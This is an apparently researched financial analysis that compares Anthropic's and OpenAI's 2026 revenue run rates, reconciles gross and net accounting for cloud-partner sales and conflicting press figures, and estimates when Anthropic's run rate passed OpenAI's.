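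Anthropic's method also had to pass the outside audit of its annual accounts, which is more scrutiny than Dresser's estimate received. SEC staff can challenge a company's accounting when they review a filing, but a review is not official approval. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 states that the SEC has not passed judgment on whether the document is accurate or adequate. The letters between Anthropic and the SEC would be better evidence than either company's claims about the other, and Axios expected them to become public and to include Anthropic's justification.

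Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue totals should not be compared directly, even if both companies follow the accounting rules correctly. Similarly, a shop and a website that sells on commission would report very different revenue from the same customers.

### Restating the $65 billion as net revenue

The simplest way to make the comparison fairer is to take the partners' cut out of Anthropic's run rate. If *s* is the share of Anthropic's sales that go through partners, and *c* is the share of those sales that the partners keep, then in billions of dollars:

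net run rate = 65 × (1 − *s* × *c*)

With 48% of sales going through partners who take a 16% cut, the partners keep 7.7% of all revenue, and the net run rate is $60 billion.

For Anthropic's net run rate to fall to OpenAI's $40 billion, partners would have to keep about 38% of Anthropic's total sales (*s* × *c*). If they kept half of every sale they handled, about 77% of sales would have to go through them. With the actual share of 48%, they would have to keep about 80 cents of every dollar they handled. Even if every customer bought Claude through a partner, the cut would have to be 38%, slightly more than the highest rate the S-1 figures suggest.

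| Basis for the deduction | Partners' cut as a share of all revenue | Anthropic's net run rate | Lead over OpenAI's $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed source in Axios | 6–10% | $58.5–61.1 billion | $18.5–21.1 billion |
| Reuters calculation for 2025, from 龙 | 7.7% | $60 billion | $20 billion |
| S-1 figures for the first half of 2026, from Haranas | about 17% | $54 billion | $14 billion |
| Dresser's April memo, from Fortune | 27% | $48 billion | $8 billion |
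| Break-even | 38% | $40 billion | none |

The 6–10% range comes from a person familiar with Anthropic's finances, who spoke to Axios before the S-1 was public. It fits the 2025 accounts well but is far below the figure for the first half of 2026. The source may have used older accounts or counted only some of the fees. The S-1 figure is the best of these estimates because it comes from the company's filing and covers the six months just before the July run rate. Applying it reduces Anthropic's lead from $25 billion to about $14 billion.

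Applying Dresser's proportion deducts more than the accounts support, and Anthropic is still about $8 billion ahead of OpenAI. Her objection could change which company was ahead in April, but by the end of July Anthropic had grown too much for that. Subtracting a flat $8 billion instead would leave a net run rate of $57 billion, but this is too high because partner sales grew along with the rest of Anthropic's business.

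The partners' cut in July could have been higher than the average for the first half of the year. If their terms changed during the spring, the fees would have been low in the first quarter and high in the second. In the most extreme case, Anthropic paid the whole $2.8 billion in the second quarter, when its revenue was $11.555 billion. The fees would then have been 24% of revenue, and at that rate the net run rate in July would be about $49 billion. Anthropic must have paid some fees in the first quarter, so the net run rate was probably higher than that, unless the cut rose again in July.

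Computing costs are a bigger uncertainty. According to Haranas, Anthropic's computing expenses include "infrastructure costs associated with serving customer workloads through partner channels". Under a different kind of deal, the partner would run the model at its own expense and pay the developer a smaller share of the price. If OpenAI's partner sales worked that way, a fair comparison would also have to subtract these computing costs from Anthropic's partner sales.

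The size of that deduction depends on how Anthropic divides its computing between serving customers and training and research. If half of its $8.95 billion in computing costs went to serving customers, and those who came through partners used computing power in proportion to what they paid, serving the partners' customers would have cost about $2.1 billion, or 13% of revenue. With the partners' fees, the total deduction would be about 30%, leaving a net run rate of about $45 billion and a lead of only $5 billion. The lead would disappear if serving customers took up about 80% of Anthropic's computing costs, which is unlikely for a company that spends heavily on training new models.

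All these calculations leave OpenAI's $40 billion unchanged. Investors could also get a like-for-like figure by grossing up OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method.

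## OpenAI's $40, $70 and $50 billion figures

News organizations reported three run rates for OpenAI between August and October 2026: more than $40 billion in mid-August, nearly $70 billion on September 29, and about $50 billion on October 8. For the nine days between the last two reports, OpenAI seemed to have a run rate close to Anthropic's. Both of those figures describe OpenAI at about the end of September, so the $20 billion difference must come from counting different things or from a mistake, not from lost business. Axios later explained the $70 billion figure as a gross-up.

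### More than $40 billion in August

The August figure may have included revenue that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Dina relays a report from The Information in which a person with knowledge of the figure said it included OpenAI's income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud platform.

That is odd, because a run rate from mid-August should reflect sales in July or early August. Perhaps OpenAI, or whoever passed on the figure, added the Azure money back to keep the number comparable with earlier ones. The calculation could also have used a period reaching back to April, but that would have given a much lower result for a company growing this fast. Or the person may have been wrong. If the person was right, OpenAI's actual run rate in mid-August was lower than reported and may not have reached $40 billion.

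Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026), published the day after Bloomberg's report, also treated $40 billion as a level OpenAI was about to reach.

### The April agreement with Microsoft

On April 27, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same summary of an amended agreement between them. Four of its terms affect OpenAI's revenue or what it keeps of that revenue:

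- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue.
- OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, at the same percentage as before but with a cap on the total.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider.
- Microsoft keeps its license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026), the deal freed OpenAI to sell through Microsoft's rivals, such as Amazon, and in exchange Microsoft stopped sharing the revenue from the OpenAI products it resells on its cloud.

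Suppose a customer paid Microsoft $100 for OpenAI's models on Azure, and Microsoft passed $20 of it to OpenAI. OpenAI would have recorded $20 of revenue before the agreement and nothing afterwards, even if the customer kept buying the same amount. If the customer then switched to buying directly from OpenAI, OpenAI would record the full $100. Some of OpenAI's growth after April may therefore have come from customers who already used its models through Azure, but no published figure shows how many switched.

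The lost income was probably small. In 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's cut of Azure sales made up 5% of its $3.4 billion run rate, or about $170 million a year. If that share was still 5% in April 2026, when OpenAI's reported run rate was around $24 billion, the agreement cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate rose by several times that amount in July.

OpenAI's payments to Microsoft are much larger. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026), OpenAI still pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue. On a run rate of $50 billion, that would be $10 billion a year if the percentage applied to all revenue and OpenAI had not reached the cap on these payments. OpenAI probably doesn't subtract them from its reported run rates. In 2024, The Information noted that OpenAI's net revenue might be a little lower than its reported run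 rate because Microsoft could take a cut of some direct sales, which implies that the run rate included Microsoft's share.

### Nearly $70 billion in September

On September 29, Mills reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's finances, that the company's run rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. They also said that revenue from businesses had more than doubled over the same period, and that OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the quarter than in all of 2025.

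In this story, Mills mentioned Anthropic's July run rate of about $65 billion but not gross revenue or sales through cloud partners. A reader could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic over the summer and might be ahead again.

The September report was already hard to reconcile with the August one. If OpenAI's run rate reached almost $70 billion after growing 70%, it would have been about $41 billion at the end of June. Greg Brockman told staff, according to PYMNTS, that it then grew more than 20% in July, which would have taken it to about $49 billion. Yet two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources put it at just over $40 billion. Unless OpenAI's revenue had collapsed in early August, the two reports could both be right only if they measured run rate differently.

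### About $50 billion in October

The Financial Times reported on October 8 that OpenAI's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September. It based this on documents that OpenAI had shared with its financial backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The Information reported the same figure later that day.

*AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026) cites an anonymous source who said company officials gave the number in an investor presentation. The source described it as net revenue. The presentation also showed that OpenAI's run rate had grown 77% during the third quarter, and its enterprise business's run rate 107%.

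This is the best supported of the three figures, because it appeared in company documents and, according to all the accounts, OpenAI itself gave it to investors. The growth rates in the presentation are also close to those Mills reported in September, so the September sources were probably right about OpenAI's growth, even if they were wrong about the size of its revenue.

Stocks fell in response to the lower figure. The Nasdaq index lost 1.25% that day, its worst since mid-August, and shares of companies that depend on AI spending fell further. Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, lost 5.5%, and the cloud company CoreWeave lost 8%. OpenAI was also negotiating a new funding round that could value it at about $1.4 trillion. That valuation would be 20 times a run rate of $70 billion, or 28 times a run rate of $50 billion.

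A day later, Bloomberg reported another $70 billion figure, but this was OpenAI's forecast of its run rate for the end of the year, not a figure for September.

### Who came up with the $70 billion?

News organizations gave conflicting explanations of where the September figure came from. In a follow-up on October 8, Mills wrote that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies on the same basis. Mills did not say who made the calculation. Axios was also explaining a discrepancy in its own scoop, and a difference in accounting would be less embarrassing for it than an error.

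Wheatley's source similarly said that the earlier figure, $68 billion in this version, included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners. A person familiar with the matter told CNBC the same. The account carried by Hürriyet Daily News describes these partners as "companies like chipmaker Nvidia", which is puzzling because Nvidia is mainly a chip supplier, not a cloud partner that resells OpenAI's models.

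The other accounts, which Dina collected, mostly discuss who produced the number. The Financial Times attributed it to "attempts by OpenAI's own investors to produce a direct comparison" with Anthropic. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributes the earlier number to OpenAI.

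The Information gave the most specific explanation. A person with knowledge of OpenAI's communications said the earlier reports came from one unnamed investor's estimate. The investor made it after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company's run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

Most of these accounts can be true at once. Friar may have told investors about the 70% growth at the event that Reuters mentions, without giving a total. One investor then worked out a total to compare with Anthropic's and passed it on. Someone who heard it secondhand could easily have thought it came from OpenAI. Or Reuters' source may have mistaken OpenAI's year-end forecast of $70 billion for the current level.

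OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures, according to The Information. A company raising money has little reason to correct a number that makes it look bigger, at least until its own documents contradict it.

These accounts don't establish whether the investor added partner sales to OpenAI's revenue or only applied the growth rate to an old figure. If the $70 billion correctly includes partner sales, OpenAI was almost level with Anthropic at the end of September, when Anthropic's run rate was about $71 billion. If it was an arithmetic mistake, it is not evidence of OpenAI's gross revenue, and the only usable figure is $50 billion, about $21 billion less than Anthropic's.

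### Forty times 1.7

The Information does not say how the investor reached the estimate, but an obvious way to get there is to multiply the last widely reported run rate, $40 billion, by 1.7. The result is $68 billion, which is the figure CNBC reported and is also consistent with "almost $70 billion".

The calculation would be wrong because the two inputs have different starting dates. Friar's 70% measures growth from the end of June, but the $40 billion is from mid-August. By then OpenAI's run rate had already grown 35% since the start of the quarter, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, and to the Financial Times report from August. Working back from the August figure gives the run rate at the end of June:

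$40 billion ÷ 1.35 = $29.6 billion

Applying Friar's growth rate to this earlier figure gives the run rate at the end of September:

$29.6 billion × 1.7 = $50.4 billion

This is almost exactly what OpenAI told its investors. Multiplying $40 billion by 1.7 counts the growth between the end of June and mid-August twice, which makes the result 35% too high.

The match is not proof, because the inputs are rounded and the August reports said "more than" $40 billion. Using the 77% growth from the investor presentation instead of Friar's 70% gives $52.4 billion. But either calculation explains nearly all of the difference between the September and October figures without any partner sales. A true gross-up would have matched the $68 billion only by coincidence.

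The growth rates in the September report also favor this explanation. Cloud partners sell mostly to businesses, and OpenAI's business revenue was growing faster than its consumer revenue. Business revenue would make up a larger share of a gross figure than of a net one, so the gross figure would probably have grown faster. But the September sources gave growth of "more than 70%", about the same as Friar's rate. They may have combined her rate with a total from somewhere else.

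The sources who described the $68 billion as gross may have been honest. If the $40 billion in August included money from Microsoft's Azure sales, any figure calculated as a multiple of it also included some partner revenue. A source who knew this could have said that the figure counted revenue from partners, and a reporter could have taken that to mean it counted the full price of partner sales.

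### Could partner sales add $20 billion?

A true gross-up would require OpenAI to be leaving $18 billion to $20 billion a year in partner sales, or at least $1.5 billion a month, out of its net revenue. Microsoft is the most likely source, since Azure has sold OpenAI's models for years. Neither company disclosed the value of those sales in the April announcement, so the best available test is a rough estimate from the 2024 figures.

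OpenAI's cut of Azure sales was then about $170 million a year. If Microsoft was passing on 20% of what customers paid, the same rate that OpenAI pays Microsoft, Azure customers were spending about $850 million a year on OpenAI's models, equal to a quarter of OpenAI's run rate. If those sales had grown as fast as OpenAI's own revenue, they would have been about $12.5 billion a year by the end of September 2026. OpenAI now receives none of this money, so a gross-up would add all of it, bringing the total to $62.5 billion.

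That is below $68 billion, but not by enough to rule out a gross-up. Azure sales may have grown faster than the rest of OpenAI's business since 2024, or Microsoft may have passed on less than 20%. At a rate of 14%, the same calculation gives almost $18 billion. OpenAI may also have had partner sales through Amazon by September, although that channel was only a few months old.

Compared with Anthropic's figures, $20 billion looks somewhat high. Partners kept about 17% of Anthropic's gross revenue in the first half of 2026, when they handled almost half of its sales. If OpenAI's $50 billion net were $70 billion gross, partners would be keeping almost 29% of what customers spent on its models. OpenAI also has far more consumers, who mostly pay it directly. Sacra estimates that businesses account for just over 50% of OpenAI's revenue. However, Microsoft now keeps the whole price of an Azure sale,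 while Anthropic's partners keep only part of theirs, so the percentage that partners keep could be higher for OpenAI even with fewer partner sales.

A more basic problem with adding Azure sales to OpenAI's revenue is that Anthropic's method applies only to sales in which the developer is the principal. After April, Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models under its own license and paying OpenAI nothing for each sale, so it would be hard to argue that OpenAI was the principal. Applying Anthropic's method strictly would exclude those sales and gross up only sales through other partners. The result would probably be much closer to $50 billion than to $70 billion.

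A total that includes Azure sales could help measure demand. If it was $70 billion, customers were spending nearly as much on OpenAI's models as on Anthropic's, whichever company received the money. But the total would not be OpenAI's revenue under either company's accounting method.

### OpenAI's run rate at the end of July

The October figure also allows an estimate of OpenAI's run rate on July 31, the date of Anthropic's $65 billion figure. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's run rate was $50 billion at the end of September, that it had grown 70% since the end of June, and that it grew by the same percentage each month.

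Dividing $50 billion by 1.7 gives $29.4 billion at the end of June. Growth of 70% over three months is about 19.3% a month, because 1.193 cubed is about 1.7. One month of growth at that rate gives about $35 billion at the end of July.

OpenAI was only "approaching" $50 billion, and the investor presentation showed 77% growth instead of 70%. The table shows the effect of these differences, still assuming steady growth.

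| Run rate at the end of September | Growth since the end of June | End of June | End of July |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 70% | $29.4 billion | $35.1 billion |
| $50 billion | 77% | $28.2 billion | $34.2 billion |
| $48 billion | 70% | $28.2 billion | $33.7 billion |
| $48 billion | 77% | $27.1 billion | $32.8 billion |

The assumption of steady growth is the weakest of the three, but there is some evidence for it. Brockman's figure of more than 20% growth for July is close to the estimate's 19.3%. Growth of 20% from $29.4 billion gives $35.3 billion, and growth of 25% gives $36.8 billion. If OpenAI had instead added the same dollar amount each month, its run rate at the end of July would have been $36.3 billion.

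Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Friar also told a staff meeting on July 29 that annualized recurring revenue in July had already exceeded the total for the second quarter. She probably meant the increase in run rate, since any growing company has a higher run rate than it did last quarter. In the estimate, OpenAI's run rate rose by about $5.7 billion in July. Its reported run rate of around $24 billion in April implies a rise of about $5.4 billion over the rest of the second quarter, so her remark narrowly fits the estimate.

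OpenAI's booked revenue supports the June starting point. Sacra puts second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or $26.8 billion annualized. A run rate that rose steadily from $24 billion to $29.4 billion over the quarter would average $26.7 billion. If it had risen to $40 billion by the end of June, as the $68 billion figure requires, the average would have been about $32 billion and the quarter's revenue about $8 billion.

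The same trend puts OpenAI's run rate at about $38 billion on August 13, slightly below the more than $40 billion that Bloomberg reported that day. Growth may have been faster early in the quarter than later, or the extra $2 billion or so could be the Azure money that The Information's source described. That would be about 5% of the reported total, the same share as in 2024, but the numbers are rough enough that the match could be a coincidence.

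Sacra dates the $40 billion to July, which doesn't fit the other evidence. OpenAI's run rate would have had to grow about 36% that month, from $29.4 billion. Brockman probably wouldn't have described that as more than 20%, and the reported growth of 35% by mid-August would mean there was no growth in the first half of August.

If OpenAI's run rate was $35 billion, Anthropic's lead at the end of July was about $30 billion instead of the $25 billion in the August reports, and its run rate was almost 1.9 times OpenAI's instead of 1.6 times. Subtracting the partners' cut, which was 17% of revenue in Anthropic's S-1 figures, lowers Anthropic's run rate to $54 billion and its lead to about $19 billion.

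Anthropic was also ahead in July if the $70 billion was a true gross-up. In that case, OpenAI's gross run rate was 1.4 times its net run rate at the end of September. The same ratio puts OpenAI's gross run rate at about $49 billion at the end of July, $16 billion less than Anthropic's $65 billion. Even if partner sales already added the full $20 billion in July, OpenAI would have been at $55 billion, $10 billion behind.

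## When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Based on the figures available at the time, Anthropic's run rate passed OpenAI's in late March 2026. Subtracting the cloud partners' cut from Anthropic's revenue probably moves the date to the first half of April. Even on assumptions that favor OpenAI, Anthropic was ahead by mid-May.

### Both run rates by date

Anthropic announced its run rate several times in the first half of 2026, and Willison collected the statements with their dates. The $9 billion figure for the end of 2025 comes from the April 6 announcement, three months later.

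OpenAI's figures come from more sources. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, confirmed in a blog post that the run rate was above $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to Jones's *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*. Insiders put it at $21.4 billion on that date and more than $25 billion in February, according to GMT8 Press's *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026). On March 31, OpenAI announced revenue of $2 billion a month, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month* (2026).

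| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | about $9 billion (company statement) | more than $20 billion (company statement); $21.4 billion (press report) |
| February 12, 2026 | $14 billion (company statement) | – |
| End of February | – | more than $25 billion (press report) |
| Early March | more than $19 billion (press report) | – |
| March 31 | – | about $24 billion, from $2 billion a month (company statement) |
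| April 6 | more than $30 billion (company statement) | – |
| May | more than $47 billion (company statement) | – |
| End of July | more than $65 billion (press report) | – |
| Mid-August | – | more than $40 billion (press report) |
| End of September | about $71 billion (calculated from a filing) | about $50 billion (press report); an earlier press report said almost $70 billion |
| End of October | about $81 billion (filing) | – |
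| End of November | – | about $50 billion (press report) |

The apparent fall in OpenAI's run rate in March is probably due to rounding. A run rate of $25 billion is $2.08 billion a month, which a company would naturally announce as $2 billion. The true figure at the end of March could also have been higher. The run rate had grown about 8% a month in January and February, and another month at that pace would have taken it to $27 billion.

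The table has no OpenAI figure between March and August, but the growth rates that came out in October imply one of about $29 billion at the end of June.

### Finding the date

The companies' own statements indicate that Anthropic passed OpenAI between February 12 and April 6. On February 12 Anthropic was at $14 billion and OpenAI was above $20 billion. By April 6 Anthropic was above $30 billion, and OpenAI had announced the equivalent of $24 billion less than a week earlier. The press report that put Anthropic at $19 billion narrows the period to about the five weeks before April 6.

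Estimating a date inside that range requires an assumption about how Anthropic grew. The Information wrote on the day of the April announcement that the run rate had been $19 billion about a month before. If the run rate grew by a constant percentage each day from $19 billion on March 6 to $30 billion on April 6, it rose about 1.5% a day and reached $24 billion on March 22. Moving the starting date by a week in either direction changes the estimate by three or four days. Assuming constant percentage growth from the $14 billion in February instead, without using the press report, also gives about March 22.

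The table below repeats the calculation with different deductions for the partners' cut. The 7.7% deduction comes from Anthropic's 2025 accounts, the 17% from its accounts for the first half of 2026, and the 27% from Denise Dresser's April memo to OpenAI's staff. The two right-hand columns use the low and high estimates of OpenAI's run rate at the end of March, and both assume it then rose steadily to $29.4 billion by the end of June. The dates after April 6 assume that Anthropic's run rate reached $47 billion in mid-May.

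| Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI at $24 billion at the end of March | OpenAI at $27 billion at the end of March |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | March 22 | March 30 |
| Less 7.7% | March 27 | April 5 |
| Less 17% | April 4 | April 14 |
| Less 27% | April 17 | April 26 |

The 17% row gives the best estimate of when Anthropic passed OpenAI on a like-for-like basis. Partners may have kept a smaller share in the first quarter than in the second, in which case it happened a little earlier.

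OpenAI's formula could make the date even later. According to GMT8 Press, OpenAI multiplied its income from the past four weeks by 12. Taken literally, that covers only 48 weeks and makes the run rate about 8% lower than Anthropic's multiplier of 13 would. "Four weeks" may loosely mean "a month", in which case no correction is needed. If it means exactly four weeks, OpenAI's $27 billion run rate for the end of March becomes about $29 billion, and Anthropic's reported run rate passed it around April 5. Applying both this correction and the 27% deduction gives the latest date, in the first half of May.

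According to the same report, OpenAI's run rate would have been around $30 billion if based only on its peak week. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's, which was based on an ordinary four weeks, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was still level with Anthropic in early April.

Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* compared the two companies' latest statements as soon as Anthropic made its announcement, and noted that their methods differed slightly. The Information thought Anthropic was likely ahead even after accounting for the difference in how the two companies record cloud sales. That judgment holds if the adjustment lowers Anthropic's run rate by 7.7%. If it lowers it by 17%, Anthropic's run rate on April 6 was about $25 billion, too close to OpenAI's to tell which company was ahead.

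All of this depends on the $30 billion figure being true, and some people doubted it. Willison mentions that Ed Zitron, a writer critical of the AI industry, was extremely skeptical. Willison answered that Anthropic put its run rates in fundraising announcements, where lying to investors would be securities fraud, and that the real accounts would come out in the S-1 anyway. This is a good argument that Anthropic didn't make up the number, but a weaker one that it didn't choose a flattering way to calculate it. The quarterly revenue later published in the S-1 was consistent with growth on roughly this scale.

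### Amodei's prediction and Epoch AI's forecast

In a Fortune cover story in December 2025, when OpenAI was more than twice Anthropic's size, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year, calling this "maybe even the most likely world" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*). Anthropic passed OpenAI by run rate about four months later.

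The prediction was bolder than Anthropic's own plans. In mid-December the company projected a run rate of $32 billion for the end of 2026, with a conservative goal of $28 billion, according to The Information. Anthropic could pass OpenAI at $32 billion only if OpenAI grew by less than about 50% from its $21.4 billion, and OpenAI was reportedly budgeting for growth of about 120%. Amodei either expected OpenAI to fall well short of that or put little weight on his own company's projection.

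Anthropic's $32 billion projection was too low. Its run rate reached $30 billion in early April and was more than twice the projection by the end of July. A later projection was also too low. Around the beginning of June, The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reported that Anthropic had told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July. The run rate had already passed $47 billion by then, so meeting this projection required little further growth. The reported result was 30% above $50 billion.

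Epoch AI also forecast the crossing before it happened. It fitted a constant growth rate to each company's run rate, starting from when that company first reached $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate was growing 3.4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold. Extending the two trends put the crossing in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a 90% interval from February 2026 to April 2027.

The true date was inside the interval but four or five months earlier than the central estimate. Almost all of the error came from the projection for Anthropic. OpenAI reached roughly $40 billion in August, close to its projection, after a slow spring and a fast July. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the end of December and April 6, a pace that would multiply it nearly a hundredfold over a year.

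A second version of the forecast was less accurate. Epoch AI had found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth slowed to about 7 times a year after July 2025. A model with this slowdown fitted the data somewhat better than one without it, but predicted that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in December 2026. The slowdown may have been real, but it had ended by the time it mattered for the forecast. Epoch had warned that its intervals reflected only statistical noise in the past data, not everything that could change.

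### Outside trackers

Outside estimates of these companies' revenue come in two broad kinds. The first compiles published information. Epoch AI's database, for example, converts company disclosures and media reports into dated, annualized figures. Any errors in those reports about timing or method carry over into the database, and it can't show that a company's sales have changed direction until someone publishes a new figure.

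To forecast OpenAI's run rate for June 2027, the forecasting group FutureSearch started from the "approaching $50 billion" that OpenAI gave investors. It described that net figure as a cleaner baseline than gross billings. A forecaster who had used $70 billion as the baseline in early October would have started 40% too high.

The second kind tries to estimate revenue before it is reported, using past figures to convert signs of demand that outsiders can see, such as web traffic, app downloads or card payments, into revenue. OpenRouter, which passes developers' requests on to many different models, is one public source of such data. Forlini uses it as evidence that a new Google model was taking market share in late November. These signs are weakest for business sales, where Anthropic is biggest. A company that buys Claude through its Amazon account doesn't visit Anthropic's website, and the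 price it pays depends on a private contract.

### How fast both companies were growing

In their August analysis for Epoch AI, You and Bye focused more on how fast the two companies were growing together than on which was ahead. Combining their revenue avoids mistaking a shift of customers from one company to the other for growth in the whole market. OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion. That was remarkable growth for a company of its size, but Anthropic had grown much faster.

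The combined run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then went from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. You and Bye offered two possible explanations for the acceleration. It could be a one-time effect of coding agents becoming good enough for real work around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released its model Opus 4.5. OpenAI had a similar surge with ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability could attract another wave of customers, in which case growth might stay high for years.

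They also saw slight signs that growth slowed within 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again. They warned against reading much into this because the dates of the underlying reports were so uncertain.

Later figures make the slowdown clearer. If OpenAI's run rate was $35 billion at the end of July, as estimated, and $50 billion in October, the two companies' combined run rate grew 31% in three months, from about $100 billion to about $131 billion. At that pace it would almost triple in a year, compared with the 7.5 times a year that You and Bye calculated for the first part of 2026. This favors the one-time explanation so far, but three months is a short period and much of the weakness came from one company at a time.

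### The gap after July

Anthropic's lead shrank in August and September, then grew again in October. The table uses the estimate of OpenAI's run rate for July. It assumes that the run rate stayed at $50 billion through October, since the reports give about that figure for the end of both September and November.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Lead as reported | Lead with 17% deducted from Anthropic |
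|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of July | $65 billion | $35 billion | $30 billion | $19 billion |
| End of September | $71 billion | $50 billion | $21 billion | $9 billion |
| End of October | $81 billion | $50 billion | $31 billion | $17 billion |

OpenAI came closest to catching up at the end of September. Anthropic's run rate had risen only about 9% in two months, while OpenAI's had risen by more than 40%. Deducting 30% from Anthropic's figure would have made the companies level. The accounts don't support a partners' cut that large, but adding a rough estimate of the computing costs of serving the partners' customers brings the deduction to about 30%. If revenue excludes both, neither company was clearly ahead.

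It is unclear why Anthropic's growth slowed. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, called this the biggest open question about the company's finances, because Anthropic has committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in computing costs and needs growing revenue to pay for them. Summer holidays may be part of the reason. OpenAI's new model and coding products were also selling well during those months, and some of its new business customers could have come from Anthropic, but the published figures don't show how many switched.

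The slowdown didn't continue into October. The second amendment to Anthropic's S-1 put the run rate at about $81 billion on October 31, a figure the previous amendment had left blank. Ehsan calculates that this was about $10 billion, or 14%, higher than a month earlier.

Labor Day explains a little of the jump. Most American offices close that day, which fell within the 28 days to September 30. The 28 days to October 31 had no holiday that businesses observe as widely. Losing one of 20 working days could have lowered September's usage fees by 5% at most, and only if every customer were an American business that never used Claude on weekends. Even a 5% reduction would account for less than $4 billion of the $10 billion increase. The rest was either real growth or unusually heavy use in October, and only later figures will show which.

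OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below what the company had expected internally, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Forlini summarizes. The Journal attributed the shortfall at least partly to the poor reception of GPT-6.2, the company's newest model. One early tester praised the model's ability to operate a computer, but said he hated some aspects of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding.

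A shortfall of 20% means that OpenAI had expected about $62.5 billion by the end of November. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to the $70 billion it forecast for December would have produced almost exactly that figure, so the internal expectation and the forecast OpenAI gave investors in October were probably the same plan. To reach $70 billion after November, OpenAI would have needed to grow 40% in a single month.

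OpenAI's main business may also have shrunk slightly while the total stayed flat. Advertising had a run rate of $1 billion at the end of August and $2 billion before the holiday shopping season. If the total stayed the same while advertising grew, income from subscriptions and usage must have fallen by several hundred million dollars a year, but a total of "roughly $50 billion" is too imprecise to confirm a change that small. OpenAI told Forlini that its advertising was "scaling rapidly" and that the run rate of its business sales had doubled in the third quarter. Both statements are consistent with the flat total, since the doubling came before the stall.

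Anthropic's filing stops at October 31, so it has no November figure to compare with OpenAI's. If Anthropic's run rate had stayed flat that month, it would still have been $31 billion ahead of OpenAI's at the end of November. It would have had to fall almost 40% in four weeks for the two to be equal.

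## What booked revenue shows

Anthropic booked $16.956 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI booked about $10 billion. These totals test the August reports better than another run rate would, because they cover three full months and project nothing. They come late, though. Investors heard about the $65 billion run rate in August, but Anthropic's accounts for July didn't come out until November 2.

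### Anthropic's revenue by quarter

Anthropic's original S-1 had results for six quarters, ending in June 2026. It gave only a ratio for the third quarter, 86 times the revenue of the last quarter of 2024, which Cape Fear Advisors converted to about $16.9 billion. Some critics accused Anthropic of hiding a slow quarter. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that 26 days was too short to prepare accounts to the standard of an S-1, and expected them in the next amendment. The accounts appeared a week later, in Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*.

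| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Change from the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $376 million | – |
| April–June 2025 | $787 million | +109% |
| July–September 2025 | $1,382 million | +76% |
| October–December 2025 | $2,040 million | +48% |
| January–March 2026 | $4,731 million | +132% |
| April–June 2026 | $11,555 million | +144% |
| July–September 2026 | $16,956 million | +47% |

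The last two figures and the one for the third quarter of 2025 come from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from Sacra, and Fortune (2026) took the $787 million from Bloomberg's report on Anthropic's investor documents. The other two are calculated by subtraction. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at $2.545 billion for the first nine months of 2025 and $4.585 billion for the full year, which leaves $2.040 billion for the fourth quarter.

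Only Anthropic's annual totals are audited. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) lists them as $41 million for 2023, $386 million for 2024 and $4.6 billion for 2025. Rijo notes that the interim accounts are unaudited, so the full-year audit could still require changes to any 2026 figure. But Anthropic is legally liable for false statements in the filing, audited or not, and the total for the first half of 2026 was the same in October and November.

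Anthropic's revenue from 2023 to the end of September 2026 adds up to about $38.3 billion. Its run rate had passed $65 billion two months earlier, but its total revenue since its founding was still below that amount.

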